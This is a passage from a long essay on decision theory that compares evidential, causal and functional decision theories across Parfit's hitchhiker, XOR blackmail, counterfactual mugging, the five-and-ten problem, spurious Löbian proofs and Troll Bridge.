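Eve could also avoid finding out whether she has been picked up. Suppose she can wear a blindfold and earplugs, and must decide whether to authorise the payment before she takes them off. The money will leave her account only if she is in the city. When she chooses, she doesn't know whether she is in the driver's car or still lying in the sand. Because she hasn't observed the ride, her expected values are −$10,990 for authorising the payment and −$990,000 for refusing. She authorises it, and a driver who knows about the arrangement will probably foresee that.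 In the desert, she would therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the blindfold.

A blindfold does not help a CDT agent. She assigns some fixed probability to having been picked up, and whatever that probability is, authorising the payment can only cost her money.

### Paying not to know

It is odd for a rational agent to pay to stay ignorant, because information normally can't lower her expected utility. The umbrella example shows why. Suppose "showers" and "clear" are equally common forecasts. Without the radio, the agent faces a 22.5% chance of rain, so she takes the umbrella every day for an expected utility of −1 rather than leaving it for −2.25. With the radio, she takes it after "showers" for −1 and leaves it after "clear" for −0.5, which averages −0.75. At worst, she could have ignored the radio and been no worse off.

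Economists generally hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares use this principle against EDT, because Eve, their EDT agent, does expect this. An FDT agent doesn't, because she acts as she would have committed herself to act, whatever she observes.

The reasoning about the radio relies on two assumptions that fail in the desert. The first is that what the agent hears doesn't depend on how she would respond to it. A weather forecast doesn't depend on what she would do with her umbrella, but the driver's decision depends on what she would do on learning about it. A defender of EDT can say that this dependence causes the problem, and that the principle was never meant for such cases. The second assumption is that an agent can ignore what she learns. Fiona in effect does so at the cash machine. Eve can't, because EDT conditions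 on everything she has observed, so she needs the blindfold to avoid observing it in the first place.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar case called Optional Newcomb. The agent faces the usual two boxes, but the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque one unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will then take. With 99% accuracy, the figures for an agent who knows she will follow EDT throughout are

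pay $1, don't look, take one box: $990,000 − $1 = $989,999

look, take both boxes: $11,000, as in the ordinary problem

So she pays. At these odds, she would pay any fee up to $979,000.

Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be troublesome for EDT, but they don't regard it as the worst case. The agent is paying to stop her later self from doing something she now considers a mistake, and she gets something for her money. They offer another case, Torture, in which an EDT agent pays and gets nothing.

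In Torture, kidnappers have flipped a fair coin. They will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds, and a light flashes in each. If the coin landed heads, each flash has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. If it landed tails, these chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers erase his memory after each choice, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

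In 200 such kidnappings, 100 with heads and 100 with tails, there are 20 red flashes after heads and 180 after tails if John never pays. A red flash then means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, the rigged device adds red flashes that carry no information. After heads, 10 kidnappings begin with red and so have two red flashes each, and 9 more have green followed by red, for a total of 29 red flashes. After tails, the total is 189. Since 189 of the 218 red flashes come after tails, a red flash means about an 87% chance of torture.

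Paying is therefore good news, so EDT recommends that John pay, even though the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on the lights. Neither CDT nor FDT recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that David Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, because FDT also recommends taking one box, and its reason isn't that doing so is good news.

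The argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, and Isaacs and Levinstein admit that this is controversial. On one view, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, that is true in 19 of the kidnappings with heads and 99 of those with tails, so the chance of torture is about 84% and he has no reason to pay.

Whatever the right answer is in John's case, the hitchhiker's case is closer to Optional Newcomb, because Eve's blindfold gets her out of the desert, whereas John's dollar doesn't make him any safer. The remaining objection is that Eve needs a blindfold to get home, while Fiona doesn't.

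### Is it wrong to refuse once safe?

The most direct defence of EDT is that Eve makes no mistake in the city. Under MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, which Carlsmith discusses in connection with the hitchhiker, an agent who is certain what each option would give her must choose the one that gives her the most. Eve is certain that she can keep $1,000 or give it away, and that nothing else she cares about depends on which she does.

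On this view, the figure of −$990,000 is an average over outcomes that are mostly no longer possible. Of 100 travellers who would refuse to pay, 99 die in the desert and one reaches the city, while 99 of every 100 who would pay reach it. But anyone who has reached the city has $1,000 more if she refuses, and Eve is asking what someone who has arrived should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer by pointing to the other 99. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and they find it inelegant and wasteful for an agent to rely on special commitments she could do without. Carlsmith similarly says that in the desert, he would be willing to rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. If that is worth doing, he asks, why not skip the bomb and just pay? A defender of EDT can reply that the bomb changes his options in the city, because he would lose an arm by refusing,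 while a mere wish to have been a payer still leaves him with nothing to lose.

Guaranteed Payoffs is a less comfortable principle for EDT than for CDT. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, Eve takes one box, although she knows that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would want her to take both, whether it was full or empty. The principle doesn't forbid this, because it applies only when the agent knows the payoffs. But her choice depends on whether she has looked inside, even though she knows beforehand that she would take both boxes whatever she saw. CDT agents take both boxes before and after looking, and Fiona takes one box before looking and also after seeing that the opaque box is full.

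### Could the traveller be the driver's model of her?

Another defence of EDT is that Eve may not know she has arrived. If the driver predicts her behaviour by simulating her in detail, the simulated Eve must also have the experience of standing at a cash machine, or the simulation would be a poor guide to what the real Eve would do there. So when Eve finds herself in the city, she may be the simulation, and the driver may not have decided yet whether to pick her up.

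In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) argues that this kind of uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent does not know her exact position in the story. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies this argument to the transparent boxes and concludes that EDT and CDT agents who take the uncertainty into account would leave the $1,000. In one version, the predictor runs two simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty one, and the agent should be two-thirds confident that she is in a simulation.

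Suppose the hitchhiker's driver simulates each traveller's arrival in the city once and acts correctly on the result 99 times out of 100. The simulated traveller always chooses as the real one would, and both care only about what happens to the real one. We can then count everyone who seems to be in the city, whether real or simulated.

| | Simulated travellers in the city | Real travellers in the city | Chance of being simulated |
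|---|---|---|---|
| 100 travellers who pay | 100 | 99 | 50.3% |
| 100 travellers who refuse | 100 | 1 | 99.0% |

If Eve is simulated, the real traveller's prospects are the ones worked out before the driver decided, −$10,990 if she pays and −$990,000 if she refuses. If she is real, they are −$1,000 and $0. Giving equal weight to everyone in each row, she gets

pay: (100 × −$10,990 + 99 × −$1,000) / 199 ≈ −$6,020

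refuse: (100 × −$990,000 + 1 × $0) / 101 ≈ −$980,198

So EDT now tells her to pay, even if she thinks a simulation is unlikely. Suppose the driver probably just reads faces, also with 99% accuracy, but might be running a simulation. So few real travellers who refuse reach the city that even a small number of simulated ones would matter. By the same method of counting, Eve should pay if the chance that the driver uses a simulation is more than about one in 100,000.

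This defence of CDT works only if the simulation cares whether the real traveller is rescued. Carlsmith points out that a simulated person who cares only about herself, and who expects the driver to switch her off as soon as she has chosen, has no reason to want that. If Eve is selfish in this sense, paying costs her $1,000 if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated. Paying is then worth about −$497 and refusing $0, so she refuses.

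The argument also applies to CDT. Carlsmith works out the ordinary Newcomb problem for a CDT agent who thinks it 50% likely that she is the predictor's simulation, cares only about the real agent, and is 99% confident that both versions of her take one box. Taking one box is worth $995,005 to her and taking both is worth $495,505, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this approach to Newcomb-like problems in general. They prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent has suitable beliefs about where she might be, the policies CDT recommends to her include the best ones she could have chosen in advance.

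Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor has to simulate anyone. The predictor might instead look at a person's genes, or at how similar people have behaved. In the original story, the driver studies the traveller's face in the desert and never simulates the traveller at a cash machine. If Eve is sure the driver predicted her choice this way, she knows she is the real traveller, and she refuses to pay.

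## Does the difference disappear if evidential decision theory evaluates policies?

Eve refuses to pay the driver because she evaluates one act at a time and conditions on everything she has observed, including her arrival in the city. An evidential agent could give up both habits. It could ask which policy would be the best news to have, judging this before any observations come in, and then do whatever that policy prescribes. The two rules are

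ordinary EDT: perform argmaxₐ E(U | x, a)

EDT applied to policies: find π\* = argmax_π E(U | π), then perform π\*(x)

Here π is a policy and π(x) is the act it prescribes for the observation history x. The policy rule leaves x out of the expected utilities. The agent uses x only at the end, to look up what to do.

Petra is an agent who follows the policy rule. At the cash machine, she pays without needing a blindfold, because she uses the expected utilities from before the driver decided, which are −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing. For the same reason, she leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees the million in a transparent box. She also takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem. A ray changes what she does without changing her policy, so having the policy "take the $100" is no evidence of a ray.

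Petra does what Fiona does in all three problems, and her rule looks almost the same as UDT's. In its corrected form, UDT also ranks whole policies, using probabilities from the "mathematical intuition" that *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes. If that intuition works by conditioning on having a policy, UDT is EDT applied to policies. So any remaining difference between evidential choice and the source-code account must lie in how an agent supposes that it has a given policy.

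Soares and Fallenstein also treat the choice between acts and policies as separate from the choice of how to suppose that an option is taken. They find that CDT still fails when applied to policies, in a problem they call retro blackmail. A researcher already has a copy of an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. An agent who applies CDT to policies pays, because her policy can no longer causally affect what the researcher's copy does. Petra refuses, because having a policy of refusing is evidence that the copy refuses too, so she expects no virus.

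### Whole policies without the earlier standpoint

Petra's rule makes two changes to ordinary EDT, and it helps to see what the first does alone. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that evaluate whole policies but go on conditioning on what they have seen. Their agent alternates between acting and observing, and a hidden state that it can't inspect influences both its acts and its observations. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting, which differ in how the agent predicts its next observation:

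action-evidential: P(next observation | history so far, next act)

policy-evidential: P(next observation | history so far, next act, policy for all later acts)

An evidential agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the contrast between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". Causal decision theory has only one extension to sequential decisions. They prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because an intervention carries no evidence.

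Both evidential agents must also be *time-consistent*, meaning they can adopt only a policy they would still want to follow at every later step. One example that shows how much this matters is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand, four of the possible policies have these values.

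| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The policy-evidential agent values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, because before looking it counts its later act as evidence. But it can't adopt this policy, because after looking it would take both boxes, as Eve does. So both evidential agents avoid looking and take one box. Petra doesn't care whether she looks, and takes one box either way, which Everitt and colleagues count as the winning choice.

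The hitchhiker problem would have the same result. A traveller who evaluates policies evidentially refuses to pay once she reaches the city, because she conditions on having arrived. In the desert, she therefore can't consistently plan to pay. Evaluating whole policies doesn't get her out of the desert unless she also evaluates them from her standpoint before the ride.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rains. They answer that time consistency rules out most such plans, because the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it was raining. Petra never re-evaluates her policy, so her case needs a different answer.

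Petra has to condition on having a policy, not just on behaving in a way that matches it. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and she thinks there is only a 1% chance that she would wear a yellow hat in the rain. She considers a policy of wearing the hat if it rains. Out of 1,000 days, her behaviour would match this policy on all 500 dry days and on 5 wet ones. If matching were all that having the policy meant, the chance of rain conditional on the policy would fall to about 1%. But a policy includes what she would do in the rain even on days when it stays dry, and people who would wear yellow hats in the rain get as much rain as anyone else.

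### XOR blackmail

Evidential agents seemed too reluctant to pay in the hitchhiker case, but they can also be too willing. In *XOR blackmail*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "one or the other, but not both".) The letter explains all this, and the predictor never makes mistakes. Should the homeowner pay?

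Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely termites are, so suppose the chance is 1%. Eve has the letter in her hand. If she pays, she can't have termites, and if she refuses, she must have them. So

pay: −$1,000

refuse: −$1,000,000

and she pays. Petra compares the policies as they stood before any letter came:

pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,000

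She refuses to pay, and so do agents following CDT and FDT. Out of 100 homeowners who would pay, one has termites and gets no letter, while the other 99 get the letter and lose $1,000 each. Out of 100 who would refuse, one also has termites, and only that homeowner gets a letter.

Paying the driver in the desert was also worth −$10,990, because in both problems the payer loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and the equivalent of $1,000,000 in the other. The problems differ because the driver leaves 99 in 100 refusers behind, whereas refusing the blackmailer doesn't cause termites.

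In the earlier version from Soares and Fallenstein, the victim is an AI system that trades shares. It faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. A policy of paying costs an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing, but an agent using ordinary EDT still pays.

Joe Carlsmith regards XOR blackmail as the most damaging counterexample to EDT he knows of. He imagines the predictor repeating the trick every day, so that an EDT agent keeps receiving letters and paying. He also describes a more aggressive predictor, who gives termites only to the people she predicts won't pay, but sends letters to everyone. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000, so Petra pays. Under her rule, whether she pays depends on whether payers really have fewer termites.

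Noticing her craving could help the smoker, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eve pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Before the letter arrives, her willingness to pay is uncorrelated with whether her house has termites. The predictor creates the correlation by never sending letters to payers with termites or to refusers without them. The correlation affects Eve's choice only because she conditions on having received a letter, and Petra avoids it by judging her policy without that information.

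Petra's calculation used a 1% chance of termites for both policies, which assumes that her policy is no evidence about termites. She would pay if termites were slightly more common among people who would refuse. If 1% of people who would pay had termites and 1.1% of people who would refuse did, refusing would be worth −$11,000 and paying would still be worth −$10,990. Petra would then pay, even though paying does nothing to the termites. Fiona would still refuse, because she supposes the same chance of termites whichever output she considers.

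### Counterfactual mugging

In both the desert and the blackmail case, people with the better policy tend to end up better off, and they can usually see that they have. In counterfactual mugging, someone following the better policy can know that it has cost her money and will never pay her back. Vladimir Nesov's original version, *Counterfactual Mugging*, has heads and tails the other way round from Dai's. The predictor asks for $100 after tails, and after heads he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed it over. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

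0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. So Petra pays and Eve doesn't. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists refusal as the answer of both EDT and CDT.

It is harder to feel that Petra is right to pay here than in the desert. A traveller who pays the driver is probably alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas Petra knows she gets nothing for her $100. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Nesov noted that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be read as advice to refuse. The same page reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if the predictor were a regular part of life who often made such offers. That is easy to explain, because over many tosses a payer gains $4,950 per toss on average. But if there is only one toss and it has already landed tails,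 no later tosses can make up the loss.

A symmetrical version of the problem makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and he then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay either way is certain to end up $9,900 richer, and someone who would refuse either way gets nothing. But this doesn't clearly favour Petra over Eve, because ordinary EDT also recommends paying if Eve, having seen heads, regards paying now as good evidence that she would have paid after tails. They choose differently in the original problem because, after tails, Eve can't get the $10,000 whatever her act shows about her.

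### From which state of knowledge?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post, asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. An agent would assign them before the coin landed, but Petra no longer does. She is choosing to act on an earlier state of knowledge, one of many she could have chosen.

The point from which policies are judged matters even in this simple story. Suppose a reliable friend had glimpsed the coin and told Petra that it was 99.5% likely to be tails. She should refuse if she judges the policies from just after that conversation, because paying is then worth 0.995 × −$100 + 0.005 × $10,000 = −$49.50, but she should pay if she judges them from just before it. The two policies have equal expected value when she is just over 99% sure of tails.

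Evaluating policies from an even earlier standpoint can reverse the answer again. Before Petra knew which predictor she would meet, she might have thought she was equally likely to meet Nesov's predictor or a rival who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 after heads to anyone who would have refused Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 with Nesov's predictor and nothing with the rival, an average of $2,475. Refusing is worth nothing with Nesov's predictor and $5,000 with the rival, an average of $2,500, so from that standpoint she should refuse. Nobody has any idea how likely such a rival is, but Petra would need a probability for him to evaluate policies that early.

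Carlsmith suspects that any attractive version of EDT has to judge policies as if the agent had "forgotten" some of what she now knows, and he is willing to accept that such an agent sometimes takes a guaranteed loss of money. He worries about how much she should forget. She could go back to what she knew as a child, but she was badly informed then and may have believed in a religion she has since rejected. She could also go back to before her birth, as a soul about to enter some world, but it is unclear what such a soul would know, or whether it would know any logic.

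The agent may also never have occupied the favourable standpoint. Carlsmith replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. The predictor asks for $1,000 if the digit is odd, and pays $1,000,000 if it is even to people who would have handed over the $1,000. From the favourable standpoint, the agent knows about the offer but not the digit, yet she could have worked out the digit years before she heard of the predictor. Whether the digit is odd was also never a matter of chance, so an agent who gives each answer a probability of 50% is ignoring a mathematical fact.

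Even with the standpoint fixed, Carlsmith doubts that anyone could say which policy it favours. A soul choosing a policy for Parfit's hitchhiker might decide to pay the driver, or it might decide never to accept lifts, to discourage its younger self from setting off into the desert. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to UDT and policy-based FDT, so it isn't a reason to prefer the source-code account to Petra's.

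### When the policy itself is a symptom

Evaluating policies from an earlier standpoint removes correlations that an observation created, such as the one between paying and termites, but not correlations that existed before the agent observed anything. If a common cause shaped both the agent's policy and the payoffs, having that policy is still evidence about the cause.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half of all agents have it. An infected agent loses 10 units of utility if it goes untreated. Seeing a doctor cures the infection but reduces utility by 4. Agents who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Healthy agents who skip the doctor always meet one, while infected agents do so 20% of the time. When they meet a kitten, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy agents pet it. Both evidential agents leave the kitten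 alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor.

| | See the doctor | Skip the doctor and leave any kitten alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential agent | −4 | about −4.3 |
| Policy-evidential agent | −4 | about −3.5 |

The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor. It reasons that it would leave a kitten alone and that agents who do so are mostly healthy, and it concludes that it probably doesn't need treatment.

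The figure of −3.5 depends partly on an arbitrary detail. In the model, infected agents who meet no kitten still make a second choice, which has no effect, and each option has a 50% chance. Without that choice, the same formula would give about −5.1 for skipping the doctor, and the agent would go to the doctor. The problem is the same as in the yellow hat example, since the formula conditions on behaviour that matches the policy.

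Petra conditions on having the policy, and her result is more extreme. Of 100 agents, 50 are infected and 50 are healthy. If the petting rates describe what agents would do on meeting a kitten, 10 of the infected and 40 of the healthy would leave it alone. So Petra gives herself a 20% chance of being infected, values skipping the doctor at −2, and stays at home.

Fiona sees the doctor. She keeps her chance of infection at 50% whatever output she supposes for her decision function, because that output doesn't affect whether she has a parasite. Skipping the doctor is then worth −5 if she leaves kittens alone and −4.4 if she pets them, both worse than the −4 for seeing the doctor. A designer would agree, because installing code that ignores kittens doesn't cure an infection.

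Judging policies from an earlier standpoint can make an evidential agent worse off. In Casper's eye-colour example, a predictor fills the opaque box for brown-eyed people and leaves it empty for blue-eyed people. Suppose that the two eye colours are equally common and that everyone has a policy of either always taking one box or always taking both. Suppose also that 99% of brown-eyed people always take one box and 99% of blue-eyed people always take both. Eve looks in a mirror, sees blue eyes, concludes that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000. Petra also sees blue eyes, but she judges the policies as if she hadn't looked. She calculates that always taking one box is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box, which is empty, and gets nothing.

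Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on their observations, because a policy can always prescribe what the other agent would have done. Such a policy is always available, but an evidential agent may not pick the best policy, because she may prefer a worse one that is better evidence of a good outcome.

Petra could avoid the mistake by judging policies from the point after she looks in the mirror, but in the desert she has to judge them from before the ride. Before she learns either fact, her policy is evidence about both her eye colour and whether the driver will take her, so she can't tell from the strength of the correlation which fact to keep and which to set aside. The driver's decision depends on her policy, but her eye colour doesn't. To use that difference, she needs the notion of dependence that Fiona already has in her diagram,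 or something like Casper's test of what would stay the same if the code changed. Even then, a rule of setting aside only what depends on her policy wouldn't make her pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands tails whatever her policy is.

A defender of EDT can object that these examples are contrived in the same way as the smoking lesion, because the petting rates must come from agents who don't reason as Petra does. Everitt and colleagues concede a related mismatch between their assumptions that the agent's policy is deterministic and that its model of the world leaves every act possible. If the parasite affects how its hosts reason, Petra may learn something about her health from how she reasons. But she learns this before she compares any policies, and it counts equally for all of them.

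This is the tickle defence again, with knowledge of her own reasoning in place of a craving, and it seems to work in the case of the parasite. It leaves a gap between EDT applied to policies and the source-code account only for agents who don't know what makes them adopt their policies. But Petra has to keep that self-knowledge when she moves to her earlier standpoint, and too much of it causes a different problem. If she knows her own reasoning well enough to work out which policy it will select, she gives every other policy probability zero and can't condition on having it. Soares and Fallenstein warn of this for versions of UDT that condition on the statement that the agent's algorithm selects a given policy. They think such versions could bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

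## What does an agent that knows its own code suppose when it considers acting otherwise?

Eve, Fiona and Petra all have to suppose that they choose something they won't choose. An agent that knows its own code may be able to work out that this supposition is false. In a 2020 post, the researcher Jessica Taylor illustrated the problem with a robot that learns some physics, discovers that it is a robot, and reads its own source code, "A". It believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on a record of everything it had observed before choosing, and the output is X.

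If the robot could have done Y, there should be a possible world, with the same laws of physics, in which A receives the same observations and outputs Y. But a program's output for a given input is a matter of calculation, so no such world exists. When the robot considered Y, it was apparently considering something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159.

The problem also arises before the robot acts, because it needs to know how good Y would be. If it assumes that A outputs Y, and can also calculate that A outputs X, it has a contradiction. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the robot can prove both that doing Y would make it rich and that doing Y would ruin it.

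Treating the assumption as fiction, separate from the robot's other beliefs, still leaves a contradiction within the fiction, because anyone who supposes that the robot's code is A can calculate that A outputs X. The robot could coherently ask what A would output for a different input, but it is asking about the input it had. An agent that doesn't know its code, or has no time to run it, is uncertain what it will do and can consider both acts without contradiction.

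The *five-and-ten problem* is a simple test of what an agent that knows its own code should suppose when it considers acting otherwise. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. There is no predictor, and the agent should obviously take the $10. It is harder to explain how the agent would reach that conclusion if it can prove things about its own code.

### Supposing a different output

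Fiona supposes that her decision function has a different output. Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would write her rule with an operator called *true*, which updates an agent's beliefs to a scenario where some logical statement holds:

FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(U | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

With such an operator, an agent could also work out how likely one unproved mathematical conjecture would be if another were false. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define it, so they give Fiona a diagram, G, and let her use Pearl's *do* operator instead.

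The diagram for the five-and-ten problem has an arrow from the function's output to the act and one from the act to the money. Fiona sets the output to "take $5" and gets $5, then sets it to "take $10" and gets $10. She can do this even if she has already worked out that she will take the $10, because the operator removes whatever fixed the output. She avoids the contradiction by deleting some of what she knows, so she needs to know what to delete.

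In harder cases, it is unclear which other programs would also have output Y if A had. One program might differ from A by only a blank line. Another might reach the same answers by a different method, though nobody has proved that the two always agree. Fiona's diagram has to include the answers for such programs. Pearl explained how to find the arrows in causal diagrams by observation and experiment, but nobody can make a sum come out differently to see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the logical arrows "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can handle it.

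They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its negation is probably contradictory. Fiona also needs to answer only a few kinds of question, such as how a forecast would change if her output did.

The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Taylor's robot knows what A outputs. Mathematicians do sometimes assume what they believe to be false, in a proof by contradiction, but then they want to reach a contradiction. Taylor thinks no account of logical counterfactuals could be fully satisfactory, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction.

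### Conditioning on the output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, which some of the theory's supporters hope to develop. The agent would treat the output of its function as a piece of news:

argmaxₐ E(U | FDT(P, x) = a)

Unlike an ordinary EDT agent, this agent conditions on a statement about a function rather than on a physical act, and it uses the observation x only to identify which output it is considering. It would therefore pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It would need no diagram, because its own probabilities would connect the output to a predictor's forecast.

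Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this version because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. If "A outputs Y" is false and the agent has worked out all the consequences of what it knows, the agent gives the statement probability zero, and the usual ratio for conditional probability is undefined. EDT has the same trouble with acts of probability zero, but a defender of EDT can say there is always some chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent act unexpectedly. That defence doesn't work for logical statements, because a cosmic ray can't change what a function outputs.

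A robot that hasn't finished working out what A does might give each output a probability of 50%, in which case the ratio is defined. How long it stays defined depends on how much more the robot works out. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shares Soares and Fallenstein's worry about versions of UDT that condition on a policy, because an agent that knows too much about its own probabilities may deduce that it won't take certain acts.

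*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses a version of the cosmic ray problem to show that adding a little uncertainty doesn't guarantee reasonable expectations. Demski has suggested that an agent should treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios. The agent would then have an expected utility for every act, but would still need some reason to trust those expected utilities.

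### Proving what each act leads to

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses proof search as an alternative to diagrams. Vladimir Slepnev described a precise version in 2011, according to Benson-Tilsen. The agent has its own source code and that of its universe. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do *a*, I get *u*", and takes the act with the highest proven utility. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

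This seems to avoid impossible suppositions, but in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent doesn't take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get $1,000,000". These statements cause problems only if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10.

It sometimes can, because of *Löb's theorem*. For any statement S, if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. *Embedded Agency* applies the theorem to an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument goes as follows.

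1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. Peano arithmetic can follow steps 1 to 5, because it can describe the agent's code and the universe's code.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
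8. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and S is true. But S is true only because the agent takes the $5, and it takes the $5 because it has proved S. Researchers call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking doesn't help the agent, since the proof is correct.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, shows how someone else could exploit it. In the example, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can send a valid but spurious proof, which will pass the agent's checks.

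### Does the order of the search matter?

The agent in the eight-step argument needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. An agent that treated both options alike could look for a proof of what each act yields and then compare the amounts. If it starts with the shortest proofs, it soon finds that the $5 bill is worth $5 and the $10 bill is worth $10, and it takes the $10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that this depends on the universe being simple. If someone replaces the universe's code with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the proofs of these true values get longer while the spurious proofs stay about the same length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

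Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when an idealised agent of this kind, one that can tell whether any given statement is provable, goes wrong. For each act, the agent goes through the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove it gets if it takes that act. It then takes the act with the higher recorded amount. In the five-and-ten problem, if ties go to the $10, its choice depends on which amounts it checks first.

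| First amount checked for the $5 | First amount checked for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 |

With the first order, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would lead it to record $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5, so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't. With the second order, it rightly takes the $10, but only because it has "proved" that the $5 bill is worth nothing. With the third, a proof that it won't take one of the bills would lead it to expect $1,000,000 from that bill and take it, which would make the proof false. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods, so no such proof should exist, and the agent records the correct amounts.

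Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is sure to choose the best act in every such problem only if it starts, for each act, with an amount at least as high as any possible outcome. This has the same effect as an earlier remedy by Vladimir Nesov called *playing chicken with the universe*. Under Nesov's rule, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't do some act, and if it can, it immediately does that act. If arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, but the rule still stops it from proving in advance what it will do.

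Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with this, because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

### Crossing the troll's bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* explains why the chicken rule has its own problem, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

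In one version, the agent follows EDT with a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. It gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays put if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

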